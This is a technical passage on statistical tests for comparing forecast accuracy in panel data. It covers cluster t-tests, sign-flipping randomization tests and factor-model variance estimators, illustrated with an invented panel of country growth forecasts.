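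If $n$ grows along with $T$ and the dependence is strong, the theorem needs a different scaling. The plain average $\bar d_t$, without the factor $\sqrt n$, works because its $r$-th absolute moment is at most the largest such moment among the units, and common shocks keep its variance away from zero. This change doesn't affect the test statistic, because $\sqrt n$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Akgun and colleagues use the plain average here and obtain convergence at the rate $\sqrt T$ instead of $\sqrt{nT}$. They describe the variance estimator as valid for large $T$ whether $n$ is finite or infinite.

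Neither scale suits every case. Under weak dependence the variance of $\bar d_t$ goes to zero, which violates the requirement of a positive variance, so $\bar d_t$ should be multiplied by $\sqrt n$. One could cover all cases by dividing $\bar d_t$ by its own long-run standard deviation and placing the moment and mixing conditions on that ratio. The ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the true one would then have to be close to one, because the importance of an absolute error depends on the size of the true value, which may grow or vanish.

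### Clusters of periods and the t-test

The pooled test cannot detect an advantage in crises that a disadvantage in calm years cancels, and it needs a HAC estimator. Qu and colleagues therefore also divide the record into $K$ blocks of years and average all the differentials in each, which gives $R_1, \dots, R_K$. The null hypothesis is that $E[R_k] = 0$ in every block. They compute an ordinary $t$-statistic from these $K$ numbers,

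$$t = \frac{\sqrt K\,\bar R}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (R_k - \bar R)^2}},$$

and compare it with the $t$ distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Zhu and Timmermann recommended the same calculation for single series.

The textbook $t$-test assumes equal variances, which is implausible when one block contains a financial crisis. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, build on a theorem of Bakirov and Székely that removes this assumption. If the block averages are independent and normal with mean zero, unequal variances cannot raise the rejection rate above the nominal level, provided that level is low enough:

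| Level of the two-sided test | Permitted number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.3% | Any number from 2 |
| Up to 10% | 2 to 14 |
| Up to 20% | 2 or 3 |

The limits come from the least favourable pattern of variances, in which some clusters share one variance and the rest have zero variance. At strict levels, the rejection rate is highest when all clusters have the same variance, as the ordinary $t$-test assumes. At looser levels, a few clusters with zero variance can raise it. With 20 clusters and a 10 per cent level, the worst case has 14 equal variances and six zeros. A one-sided test at 5 per cent uses the same threshold as a two-sided test at 10 per cent, so it is also limited to 14 clusters and cannot be used with 30 clusters of one year each.

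The $t$-test has less power when there are few clusters. Ibragimov and Müller compare it with a test that uses the true variance. When all variances are equal, the largest loss of power is 32 percentage points with four clusters, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16. In the invented panel, four blocks of five years give a threshold of 3.18, so the pooled mean would typically have to be about 0.32 to reject equal accuracy. Treating each year as a cluster lowers the threshold to 2.09 and the required mean to about 0.21. Finance researchers widely apply a $t$-test to yearly estimates in this way, a practice inspired by Fama and MacBeth's 1973 work.

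Longer blocks protect against autocorrelation. If the yearly averages had an autocorrelation of 0.5 that decayed geometrically, the averages of neighbouring five-year blocks would have a correlation of only 0.17. Ibragimov and Müller find that with four clusters of equal variance, the size of a 5 per cent test exceeds 7.5 per cent only if the correlation between neighbouring clusters is above 0.18.

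The block averages also have to be approximately normal. Qu and colleagues obtain this by letting $n$ grow, and conclude that the test works with as few as two periods. But their argument relies on a central limit theorem across units, which can fail when units share common shocks. If $d_{it}$ is the sum of a common shock $g_t$ and independent noise, the average over many countries approaches $g_t$, so it is approximately normal only if $g_t$ is. Adding countries also does not make neighbouring years less correlated. With strong dependence between units, the blocks have to be long for their averages to be approximately normal and independent, unless the common shocks are normal and uncorrelated over time.

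Akgun and colleagues derive the $t$-test on yearly averages for a fixed number of serially uncorrelated periods. For strong dependence, they also assume that the unit-specific errors are normal. This seems to be the wrong assumption, since those errors average out as $n$ grows while the common shocks remain.

### Flipping the signs of cluster averages

Qu and colleagues offer a second test of the same null, based on Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2016), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*. If the cluster averages are independent and symmetric about zero, reversing the sign of any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, call this kind of invariance the randomization hypothesis. The researcher computes the absolute sum under all $2^K$ combinations of signs and counts how many are at least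 as large as the actual one:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^K}\sum_{\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K \in \{-1,1\}} \mathbf 1\left\{\left|\sum_k \xi_k R_k\right| \geq \left|\sum_k R_k\right|\right\}.$$

Luger's exact tests do the same with the loss differentials of a single series. Symmetry is easier to defend for cluster averages, because an average over many observations is often close to normal even if the individual differentials are skewed.

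The randomization test gives the same p-value with the $t$-statistic as with the sum, as Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*. Changing signs does not change the sum of squares $\sum_k R_k^2$, and for a given sum of squares the absolute $t$-statistic increases with the absolute sum. The randomization test and the $t$-test therefore rank the possible results in the same order and differ only in the threshold, which comes from the data in the randomization test.

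The randomization test has advantages when the variances are unequal. In simulations with eight clusters, Canay and colleagues found that the $t$-test could reject a true null much less often than the nominal 5 per cent, while the randomization test, with ties broken at random, rejected it 5 per cent of the time. When half the clusters had a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.1, the randomization test was more powerful for true means below about 0.7 and the $t$-test was more powerful for larger ones. With equal variances, the $t$-test was slightly better. The randomization test also has no upper limit on the significance level.

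The test's weakness is that it has few possible p-values when there are few clusters. Reversing all the signs never changes the absolute sum, so the smallest possible p-value with $K$ clusters is $2/2^K$. With five clusters this is 6.25 per cent, so the test can never reject at the 5 per cent level. Cai and colleagues give six clusters as the minimum for that level and five for the 10 per cent level. With more than ten clusters there are over 2,000 combinations of signs, and they suggest drawing about 1,000 at random, as one can in Luger's tests.

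Qu and colleagues define the p-value with a strict inequality, counting only the combinations that give a larger absolute sum than the actual sum. The p-value can then be exactly zero, and the test rejects too often. If the six differentials from the earlier illustration of Luger's test (5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1) were cluster averages, leaving out the ties would halve the p-value from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that two definitions of a randomization p-value can differ noticeably when there are few rearrangements, and the difference is large here. The table gives the exact size of both versions at the 5 per cent level when the cluster averages are independent, continuous and symmetric.

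| Clusters | Smallest p-value, ties included | Size, ties included | Size, strict inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

With three clusters, a p-value of zero means only that all three averages have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. Yet Qu and colleagues use three clusters of years in one of their applications and read p-values below 0.01 as very strong evidence. Their theorem limits the gap between actual and nominal size to $1.5 \times 2^{-K}$, or 18.75 percentage points for three clusters, but the true gap is 20. The two terms in the last line of the proof, $2^{1-K}$ and $2^{-K}$, sum to $3 \times 2^{-K}$, twice the stated limit. With ten clusters, it hardly matters whether ties are included. With fewer than six,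 it is better to include them and accept that the test cannot reject, or to use the $t$-test.

### Clusters of units

A researcher may instead group the countries, for example by region, and test whether two forecasts are equally accurate within each group. Qu and colleagues sum each group's loss differentials over the whole sample, divide the sum by the square root of the number of differentials, and apply the same two tests to the $K$ results. Under the null, neither forecaster has an advantage in any group, though growth may still be easier to forecast in advanced economies than in developing ones.

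The normal approximation here relies on a long record, and is easier to justify than an approximation across countries. The demanding assumption is that the groups are independent. This holds if each shock affects only one region, even if forecasts for countries within that region are strongly correlated, and fails if a shock hits several regions at once.

The $t$-test on group averages can fail badly, as the invented panel shows when its 100 countries are divided into five groups of 20. A group's average in one year has a variance of $(1 + 19 \times 0.2)/20 = 0.24$, and two groups' averages have a covariance of 0.2, so their correlation is 0.83. This is much higher than the correlation of 0.2 between countries because averaging removes most of the country-specific noise. The five averages therefore tend to err in the same direction, and their close agreement looks like strong evidence. At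 the 5 per cent level, the test rejects a true null about 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as a test that treats all 2,000 differentials as independent.

Dividing by the square root of the number of observations can also be unhelpful. The scale cancels in the pooled test, but here it changes the groups relative to each other. If countries within a group have a correlation of 0.2, this scaling gives groups of 10 and 90 countries variances in the ratio 2.8 to 18.8, while plain averages give a ratio of 0.28 to 0.21. Both versions are valid if the groups are independent, but plain averages suit the $t$-test better because their variances are more nearly equal.

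Researchers cannot rely on the data to choose the number of groups. Ibragimov and Müller show that any procedure that gains power by using more clusters when the data seem regular must reject too often for some data with fewer independent clusters. Their later paper, *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters* (2016), proposes a test of the appropriate level of clustering. This test can provide evidence against a bad grouping, but researchers still need economic knowledge to propose the groups.

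### Decorrelating the clusters

When the groups are correlated, Qu and colleagues transform them before testing. Let $A_t$ be the vector of the $K$ group averages in period $t$. They compute

$$\hat\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t A_t A_t', \qquad B = \hat\Omega^{-1/2}\sum_t A_t,$$

and apply the $t$-test or the randomization test to the $K$ elements of $B$. If the $A_t$ are uncorrelated over time and have mean zero, these elements are approximately uncorrelated with equal variances. A mean vector of zero stays zero under the transformation, so the null hypothesis is the same as before.

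In the invented panel, decorrelation restores the correct size. Suppose forecast 1's expected loss is higher by a small amount $\mu$ for every country. The $t$-statistic from the five decorrelated groups is then centred near $\mu/0.102$, with the same standard error as in the pooled test. But the threshold is 2.78, for four degrees of freedom, compared with 2.09 for the pooled test's 20 yearly averages, so the decorrelated test is less powerful against an advantage shared by all countries.

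The transformation uses only covariances within the same period, which is enough if all the shocks are equally persistent. Suppose that the common shock in the invented panel has an autocorrelation of 0.5 that decays geometrically, while everything else is uncorrelated over time. The long-run variance of the common part is then three times its ordinary variance, but $\hat\Omega$ does not reflect this. The five elements of $B$ therefore remain positively correlated, and even in a long record the 5 per cent $t$-test rejects a true null hypothesis about 18 per cent of the time. The simulations by Qu and colleagues do not cover this case, because wherever their clusters depend on each other, all the components have the same persistence. A HAC estimate of the long-run covariance matrix would account for the difference in persistence, but the cluster tests were attractive partly because they avoided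 HAC estimators.

Even $\hat\Omega$ is unreliable when the record is short. With seven regions, the researcher must estimate 28 distinct variances and covariances, perhaps from 30 annual observations. The $t$-statistic also depends on which square root of the matrix the researcher takes. The symmetric root treats all groups alike, but with the triangular root that many programs compute, the $t$-statistic depends on the order of the groups.

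### Advantages that cancel

The cluster tests have a null hypothesis about every cluster but a statistic based on the average across clusters. Akgun and colleagues show the consequence with two clusters of equal size and opposite means. Suppose forecast 1's expected loss is lower by 0.5 in advanced economies and higher by 0.5 in developing ones, and that the estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.1. A typical sample might give −0.45 and 0.55. For two clusters the $t$-statistic reduces to

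$$|t| = \frac{|D_1 + D_2|}{|D_1 - D_2|} = \frac{0.10}{1.00} = 0.1,$$

against a threshold of 12.7. Each estimate is at least 4.5 standard errors from zero, yet the test finds nothing. A longer record makes matters worse, because the sum of the estimates approaches zero and the difference between them does not. The randomization test fails too. Flipping one sign raises the absolute sum from 0.10 to 1.00, so every combination is at least as large as the actual one and the p-value is 1.

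The means do not have to be opposite for the $t$-test to miss them. Ibragimov and Müller show that, as the cluster averages become precise, a test with threshold $c$ is certain to reject in the limit if the cluster means $\mu_k$ satisfy

$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k\right)^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k^2} > \frac{c^2}{c^2 + K - 1}.$$

If some clusters share the same nonzero mean and the others have a mean of zero, the left side is the share of clusters with a nonzero mean. With five regions as clusters and a 5 per cent level, the right side is 0.66. Given a long enough record, the test therefore detects an advantage in four regions, but no length of record is enough if the advantage is in only three. With 30 yearly clusters the right side is 0.13, so the advantage must occur in at least four years. The test would miss an advantage limited to a three-year financial crisis, even if averaging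 over many countries had removed all the noise.

A rejection still implies that at least one cluster has a nonzero mean, but a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate in each cluster. To test each cluster, the researcher can apply the pooled test to it separately at the level $\alpha/K$, which is valid in long records however the clusters depend on each other. In the example with two clusters, the threshold would be 2.24, and both statistics, −4.5 and 5.5, exceed it in absolute value. The chi-square tests of Akgun and colleagues also detect such differences, because they combine the cluster averages in a quadratic form, in which opposite signs do not cancel.

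## Panels of forecasts with common factors

The pooled test of the previous section is valid under any form of dependence between countries. Researchers who are willing to model that dependence can also run other tests, such as a joint test of 25 regions on 20 years of data or a comparison of two forecasters on a single year. The usual model assumes that a few common factors, such as a financial crisis or an oil shock, affect many countries at once. A country's loading on a factor is how strongly that factor affects it. The factors can be placed in the loss differentials or in the forecast errors, and the two choices lead to different tests.

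### Factors in the loss differentials

Akgun and colleagues write each loss differential as

$$d_{it} = \mu_i + \lambda_i' f_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected differential for country $i$, $f_t$ contains the mean-zero common factors, $\lambda_i$ contains the country's loadings, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The noise may be correlated between neighbouring countries, but only weakly dependent, meaning that the variance of its average over $n$ countries goes to zero as $n$ grows. The factors cause strong dependence, because the variance of their average contribution stays above zero however many countries there are.

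The invented panel from the previous section fits this model. One factor with variance 1, a loading of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ for every country, and independent noise with variance 0.8 give the panel's variance of 1 and correlation of 0.2 between countries.

Like Diebold and Mariano, Akgun and colleagues make assumptions only about the loss differentials and none about where the forecasts came from. They chose a factor model because the OECD's growth forecasts were too high throughout 2007–2012 and because the common shocks of those years affected some economies more than others.

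Akgun and colleagues test two null hypotheses. The overall null is that the average of the $\mu_i$ over all countries is zero. The clustered null is that the average is zero within each of $G$ groups that the researcher chooses in advance. They recommend the overall null when the units are random draws from a population, such as firms in a survey, and the clustered null when the groups matter for policy. If every country forms its own group, the clustered null becomes $\mu_i = 0$ for each country.

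### Why more countries may not add precision

Suppose there is one factor with long-run variance $\omega_f^2$, and the noise is independent across countries with an average long-run variance of $\omega_\varepsilon^2$. If $\bar\lambda$ is the average loading, the pooled mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\bar\lambda^2\omega_f^2 + \frac{\omega_\varepsilon^2}{n}\right).$$

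Only the noise term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a crisis that hits every country in the same year is one event however many countries are in the panel. In the invented panel, the factor contributes 0.2 to the bracket and the noise 0.008, so only a longer record made the pooled mean much more precise.

Strong correlation between countries is sometimes harmless because the formula contains the average loading. Suppose an oil shock raises the loss differential by 1 in oil-exporting countries and lowers it by 1 in an equal number of oil-importing ones. The loss differentials of any two exporters are then strongly correlated, but the shock cancels from the pooled mean. Akgun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that at least one factor has a nonzero average loading, though they say this assumption does not affect the validity of their tests. That is true of the version that uses only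 the yearly averages, because those averages already reflect any cancellation.

### Statistics for different kinds of dependence

All but one of their overall statistics divide the pooled mean by the square root of an expression of the form

$$\frac{1}{n^2T^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\sum_{t,s} k\!\left(\frac{|t-s|}{b}\right)\tilde d_{it}\,\tilde d_{js},$$

where $\tilde d_{it}$ is $d_{it}$ minus country $i$'s average over time. The function $k$ gives less weight to pairs of years that are further apart, and $b$ is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly that weight declines. The statistics differ in the weight $w_{ij}$ that they give to each pair of countries.

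| Dependence between countries | Weight for countries $i$ and $j$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if $i=j$, otherwise 0 |
| Weak, with known distances | Falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows |
| Any | 1 for every pair |

Ignoring weak dependence distorts the test only to a limited extent. Suppose there is no common factor, but each country's differential has a correlation of 0.25 with those of four neighbours. The variance of the pooled mean is then twice what it would be under independence, and a 5 per cent test that assumes independence rejects a true null about 17 per cent of the time. This rate stays the same as $n$ grows, whereas with a common factor it rises towards 100 per cent.

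Using distances requires a way to measure them. Two countries may be far apart on the map but close in trade, and Akgun and colleagues admit that economic theory does not always help to choose between such measures. When no measure is available, they suggest estimating the variance from a subset of the countries, including all covariances within it. In their simulations, the subset has about $\sqrt n$ members.

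This works only if the subset contains neighbours. If a researcher draws 11 of the 100 countries at random, each will have on average only 0.4 of its four neighbours in the subset, and the estimate will pick up just a tenth of the additional variance. Akgun and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which countries to use. They propose trying many subsets and keeping the smallest statistic, which is safe but may reduce power.

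They advise testing for dependence between countries before choosing the statistic. For small panels they suggest the Breusch-Pagan test, which adds up the squared correlations of all pairs of countries. But the statistic with equal weights is valid in long records whether the dependence is weak or strong, so the only possible benefit of testing first is more power. Choosing a test after looking at the data may also change its size, a question they leave open.

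### Two names for one pooled test

When every pair of countries has a weight of 1, one can add up the differentials over countries before combining the years. The average of $\tilde d_{it}$ over countries is $\bar d_t - \bar d$, where $\bar d_t$ is the average differential in year $t$. The variance estimate, multiplied by $T$, therefore becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,s} k\!\left(\frac{|t-s|}{b}\right)(\bar d_t - \bar d)(\bar d_s - \bar d) = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} k\!\left(\frac{j}{b}\right)\hat\gamma_j,$$

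where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the $j$-th sample autocovariance of the yearly averages. This is a HAC estimate of their long-run variance, so the statistic is the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the yearly averages.

Qu and colleagues use the same estimate with Newey-West weights, apart from a sign error in their formula. These weights are $1 - j/J$ for lags $j$ below $J$ and zero otherwise, which corresponds to $k(x) = 1 - x$ for $x$ up to 1 and a bandwidth of $b = J$. The $\sqrt n$ in their version cancels, as explained earlier. As Akgun and colleagues point out, the two papers' statistics are equal in every sample when the kernel and bandwidth are the same. The bandwidth convention matters when comparing results, because many programs take a number of lags $L$ as input and use the weights $1 - j/(L+1)$, so that $b = L+1$.

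The papers differ only in the conditions under which they prove that this statistic is approximately normal. Akgun and colleagues assume fixed loadings and stationary factors and noise, each a weighted sum of independent shocks. Qu and colleagues assume only weak dependence over time and a limit on the moments of the scaled yearly averages. Their conditions are broader in most respects when the number of countries is fixed. When that number grows, their moment condition as stated excludes strong common factors, which the proof by Akgun and colleagues allows.

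In an earlier version of *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022) presented the factor model as a general assumption about the loss differentials. In the later version, they keep it to simplify the discussion but say that most of the tests do not need it.

### Estimating the factors

The remaining overall statistic does need the factor model. It uses principal components, a method that finds the $m$ series that together explain as much as possible of the variation in the panel. The researcher chooses factors and loadings to minimize

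$$V(m) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}\left(\tilde d_{it} - \lambda_i' f_t\right)^2.$$

In practice, the estimated factors are $\sqrt T$ times the first $m$ eigenvectors of a $T \times T$ matrix, the sum over countries of $\tilde d_i \tilde d_i'$, where $\tilde d_i$ is the vector of country $i$'s demeaned differentials. Regressing each country's differentials on the factors gives the loadings $\hat\lambda_i$ and the residuals $\hat\varepsilon_{it}$. The estimated variance of $\sqrt T\,\bar d$ is then

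$$\frac{1}{n^2T}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{t,s} k\!\left(\frac{|t-s|}{b}\right)\hat\lambda_i'\hat f_t\,\hat f_s'\hat\lambda_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t,s} k\!\left(\frac{|t-s|}{b}\right)\hat\varepsilon_{it}\,\hat\varepsilon_{is}.$$

This formula includes all covariances that come from the factors but omits those between different countries' residuals. The number of factors, $m$, therefore determines how much of the dependence it captures. With $m = 0$, only the second term remains, and the test becomes the one that assumes independence. With as many factors as the data allow, the residuals vanish and the formula gives the same result as weighting all pairs equally.

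Estimating the factors helps little in testing the overall null. In the invented panel, the factor accounts for 0.2 of the 0.208 total. Even a researcher who observed the factor perfectly would have only 20 yearly values to estimate its variance from, the same number as in the pooled test. Akgun and colleagues state in their introduction that the factor-based test has more power when the factor model is correct, but they describe the two tests' power as very similar when reporting their simulations.

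Using too few factors can make the test reject a true null far too often. Suppose the invented panel also has an oil shock, with variance 1 and loadings of 1 and −1. The oil shock explains more of the variation than the original common shock, so a researcher who allows for one factor will find the oil shock. Since its loadings average zero, it contributes nothing to the estimated variance of the pooled mean. The common shock, which does affect the pooled mean, is left in the residuals, and the formula treats it as independent noise. The estimated standard error is then about 0.022 instead of 0.102, and a 5 per cent test rejects a true null 67 per cent of the time. A test that assumes independence rejects a true null less often, about 54 per cent of the time, because it counts the oil shock as noise, which raises its standard error to about 0.032.

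Akgun and colleagues found that using one factor instead of two did not harm the overall test. But in their simulations both factors have loadings scattered around 1, so a single factor, the sum of the two, captures most of the common variation. The result does not extend to factors with opposing loadings.

They choose the number of factors with a criterion by Bai and Ng, which picks the $m$ that minimizes

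$$\ln V(m) + m\,\frac{n+T}{nT}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{nT}{n+T}\right).$$

The formula printed in their paper uses $V(m)$ instead of $\log V(m)$. This may be a misprint, but it would make the choice of factors depend on the units of measurement. In the invented panel, one factor lowers $V$ from 1 to about 0.8 and $\log V$ by 0.22. Both reductions exceed the penalty of 0.17, so both versions select the factor. If the researcher measured losses in units ten times as large, $V$ would fall only from 0.01 to about 0.008, and the printed version would select no factor, although $\log V$ would still fall by 0.22.

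They found that the criterion nearly always selects too many factors in small samples. This matters less for the overall test than selecting too few, because each additional factor brings the variance estimate closer to the one that includes all covariances.

The factors may also enter in a non-linear way, as Qu and colleagues warn:

$$d_{it} = \mu_i + g(\lambda_i, f_t) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

For example, a forecaster might do badly in a country only when a shock exceeds that country's threshold, so larger shocks affect more countries. A few linear factors can only approximate this pattern, and whatever they miss goes into the residuals. The pooled test is unaffected because it uses the yearly averages, however they depend on the shock.

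### Chi-square tests for groups of countries

The factor model is more useful for the clustered null. Let $\bar D$ be the vector of the $G$ group averages over the whole record, and let $\hat\Omega$ estimate the covariance matrix of $\sqrt T\,\bar D$. Akgun and colleagues use the Wald statistic

$$C = T\,\bar D'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar D,$$

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom under the null. As with the overall statistic, there are versions for independence, weak dependence, arbitrary dependence and estimated factors.

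The cluster $t$-test did not detect the opposite advantages of the two groups in the earlier example. Their independent estimates were 4.5 and 5.5 standard errors from zero, so $C = 4.5^2 + 5.5^2 = 50.5$, which is above the 5 per cent threshold of 5.99.

Common shocks can make such a difference between groups easier to detect, because a shock that moves both groups equally cancels from the difference. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, $C$ would be about 250. If the invented panel is divided into two groups of 50 countries, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.102 for the pooled mean. With 1,000 countries, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.013, but that of the pooled mean would fall only to 0.100. When all countries have the same loading, a larger panel therefore makes it much easier to tell where a forecaster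 does relatively well, but hardly any easier to tell which forecaster is better overall.

To allow for arbitrary dependence, the researcher estimates $\hat\Omega$ from the yearly averages of the groups, which requires more years than groups. With 20 years, the matrix has a rank of at most 19, so with 25 regions it has no inverse and $C$ does not exist. Akgun and colleagues warn that this version may perform poorly when $n$ is large relative to $T$, but the number of groups matters more than the number of countries, because the countries affect the matrix only through the group averages.

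A factor model solves the problem by reducing the number of parameters to estimate. For seven regions, the unrestricted matrix has 28 distinct entries, while a model with one factor and independent noise needs only seven loadings and seven noise variances. The resulting matrix has an inverse even when there are more regions than years. A factor model therefore also makes it possible to test whether $\mu_i$ is zero for all 100 countries with 20 years of data, although a chi-squared approximation with 100 degrees of freedom can hardly be accurate with so few years.

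The factor-based version ignores covariances between different countries' noise, on the grounds that the factors dominate. This does not affect the overall test, but it can be a problem when comparing groups. If two groups have the same average loading, the factor cancels from the difference between them, leaving only noise. Suppose each country's noise has a correlation of 0.25 with that of four neighbours in the same group. The true variance of the difference is then twice the estimated one, and a 5 per cent test with two groups rejects a true null about 14 per cent of the time, regardless of the length of the record or the number of countries.

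The theorem by Akgun and colleagues allows both correlated noise and equal loadings, so it needs a further condition. It would be enough for the factors to affect the groups so differently that every weighted combination of the group averages still depends on them, which requires at least as many factors as groups. The version for arbitrary dependence does not have this problem.

### Groups that the researcher does not know in advance

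Researchers often suspect that different forecasters are more accurate in different countries, but don't know which ones. The newest of these panel tests, from *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2025), uses the k-means algorithm to group countries so that their average loss differentials are as similar as possible within each group.

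Using the same data to find the groups and to test them produces false discoveries. Suppose the two forecasts are equally accurate in all 100 countries, and the differentials are independent with variance 1 over 20 years. Chance alone then gives each country's average differential a standard deviation of 0.22. Sorting the countries into two groups roughly separates the positive averages from the negative ones, giving group averages of about 0.18 and −0.18. A researcher who treated the groups as given would compute standard errors of 0.03 and a $C$ of about 64.

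Using the first part of the record to find the groups and the second to test them avoids this but discards data, and the result may depend on where the record is split. Akgün and colleagues instead use the full record and adjust the p-value. They first test whether two of the estimated groups have the same mean. Their p-value is the probability of a gap between the means at least as large as the observed one, considering only samples that would have produced the same groups. To compute it, they vary the gap while holding the rest of the data fixed, find which values leave the groups unchanged, and compare the observed gap with the usual distribution restricted to those values. They then combine the p-values for all pairs of groups with the p-value from a test of the overall null.

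Common factors complicate this procedure because the part of the data held fixed must be independent of the gap. An earlier method by Chen and Witten, designed for independent observations, holds fixed the part orthogonal to the gap. This also works if all countries have the same variance and the same correlation with each other, but it generally fails when they have different loadings on a common factor. Akgün and colleagues therefore use the estimated long-run covariances to subtract from each country's average the part that moves with the gap. The estimates are noisy in short records, and shrinking them towards a simpler pattern raised the test's power considerably.

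They allow any dependence between countries, including strong common factors, without estimating a factor model. They keep the number of countries fixed and let the number of time periods grow. They note, however, that modelling the dependence explicitly could add power. Factors can also serve as conditioning variables. For example, a researcher can use an indicator for a financial crisis as an instrument, as in Giacomini and White, and apply their conditional test to each group.

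For groups that are known in advance, they replace the chi-squared threshold with one that allows for the noise in $\hat\Omega$. They estimate this matrix from $B$ cosine-weighted sums of the group averages, much as the periodogram estimate for a single series uses a few slow cycles. With $G$ groups and no conditioning variables,

$$\frac{B - G + 1}{GB}\,C$$

approximately follows an $F$ distribution with $G$ and $B-G+1$ degrees of freedom. For two groups and $B = 8$, the 5 per cent threshold for $C$ is 10.8 instead of 5.99.

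All of these tests compare forecasts as issued. Akgün and colleagues know of no theory like West's for comparing the out-of-sample forecasts of estimated panel models.

### Factors in the forecast errors

The other place for the factors is in the forecast errors. Suppose each forecaster's error for country $i$ in year $t$ consists of a common shock and noise:

$$e_{1,it} = \lambda_{1i} f_{1t} + u_{1,it}, \qquad e_{2,it} = \lambda_{2i} f_{2t} + u_{2,it}.$$

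The noise terms have mean zero and are independent across countries and of the factors. Squaring both errors and subtracting gives

$$d_{it} = \left(\lambda_{1i}^2 f_{1t}^2 - \lambda_{2i}^2 f_{2t}^2\right) + 2\left(\lambda_{1i} f_{1t} u_{1,it} - \lambda_{2i} f_{2t} u_{2,it}\right) + \left(u_{1,it}^2 - u_{2,it}^2\right).$$

If both forecasters have the same factor and the same loadings, the squared shocks cancel:

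$$d_{it} = u_{1,it}^2 - u_{2,it}^2 + 2\lambda_i f_t\,(u_{1,it} - u_{2,it}).$$

This is plausible when a shock surprises everyone. A financial crisis that neither forecaster saw coming, for example, adds the same amount to both of their errors in a given country.

The last term still contains the common shock, but its expectation is zero once $f_t$ is given. The expected differential given the shock is therefore the difference between the two noise variances, whatever the size of the shock. In addition, the differentials of different countries are independent given $f_t$. A researcher can then treat the countries in a single year as a sample of independent observations and divide their average differential by the usual standard error:

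$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d_t}{s_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the differentials across countries in year $t$. With many countries this is approximately standard normal if the average expected differential, given that year's shock, is zero. If the expected differentials vary from country to country, $s_t$ includes that variation and the test becomes somewhat cautious.

Qu and colleagues established conditions for such single-year tests in a 2021 companion paper, and their panel simulations use the case of identical factors to illustrate when the null holds in every year. The test does not require a long record, a HAC estimator or stationarity, and researchers can use it to test whether one forecaster did better in a particular crisis.

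The answer may be imprecise in the years that matter most. Suppose all loadings are 1 and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Given the common shock $f_t$, the loss differential has variance $4 + 8f_t^2$. With 100 countries, the standard error of the average is 0.2 in a year without a common shock and 0.87 in a year with a shock of three standard deviations.

The result also depends on squared loss. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for forecaster 1 and 2 for forecaster 2. Under squared loss, the expected differential is −3 in every year. Under absolute loss, it is −0.80 without a common shock but only −0.12 when the shock is 3, because the noise has little effect on the average size of the error when the shock is large.

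### When the forecasters react differently to a shock

If the loadings differ, a single year can no longer tell us which forecaster is more accurate in general. Suppose the common shock has mean zero and variance 1. Forecaster 1 has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1 in every country, and forecaster 2 has a loading of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1.36. Each has an expected squared error of 2, so they are equally accurate over all possible histories. Given the shock, however, the expected differential is

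$$(1 - 0.64) f_t^2 + 1 - 1.36 = 0.36\,(f_t^2 - 1).$$

This is −0.36 in a year without a shock and 2.88 when the shock is 3. With enough countries, the single-year test will find a significant difference in almost any year. The finding is correct for that year, but it would be a mistake to infer that either forecaster is better in other years. Adding countries makes this mistake more likely because all the countries share the same draw of $f_t$.

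The same example shows how a factor in the errors turns into a factor in the loss differentials. Write $c_i = \lambda_{1i}^2 - \lambda_{2i}^2$ for the gap between the squared loadings when the factor is shared. Then

$$d_{it} = \mu_i + c_i\left(f_t^2 - E[f_t^2]\right) + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_i$ is $c_i E[f_t^2]$ plus the difference between the noise variances. Akgun and colleagues carry out a similar derivation for squared and absolute loss, starting from errors that consist only of factors. It supports their model as an approximation, but the two models do not match exactly.

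If both forecasters have the same loadings, every $c_i$ is zero. The errors can then be strongly correlated across countries while the loss differentials are uncorrelated, and the pooled mean becomes more precise as countries are added. A researcher who checked the forecast errors for common factors would find them and might needlessly give up that precision. Checks for dependence should therefore use the loss differentials, as Akgun and colleagues recommend.

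If the loadings differ, the noise in the loss differentials still contains the product of the shock and each country's own noise, so it is more variable in years of large shocks. This violates Akgun and colleagues' assumption that factors and noise are independent. The common factor in the differentials is also skewed, even if the shock is normal, because it is the square of the shock. This skewness undermines the $t$-test on yearly averages in short records, because under strong dependence the test relies on the common component being normal.

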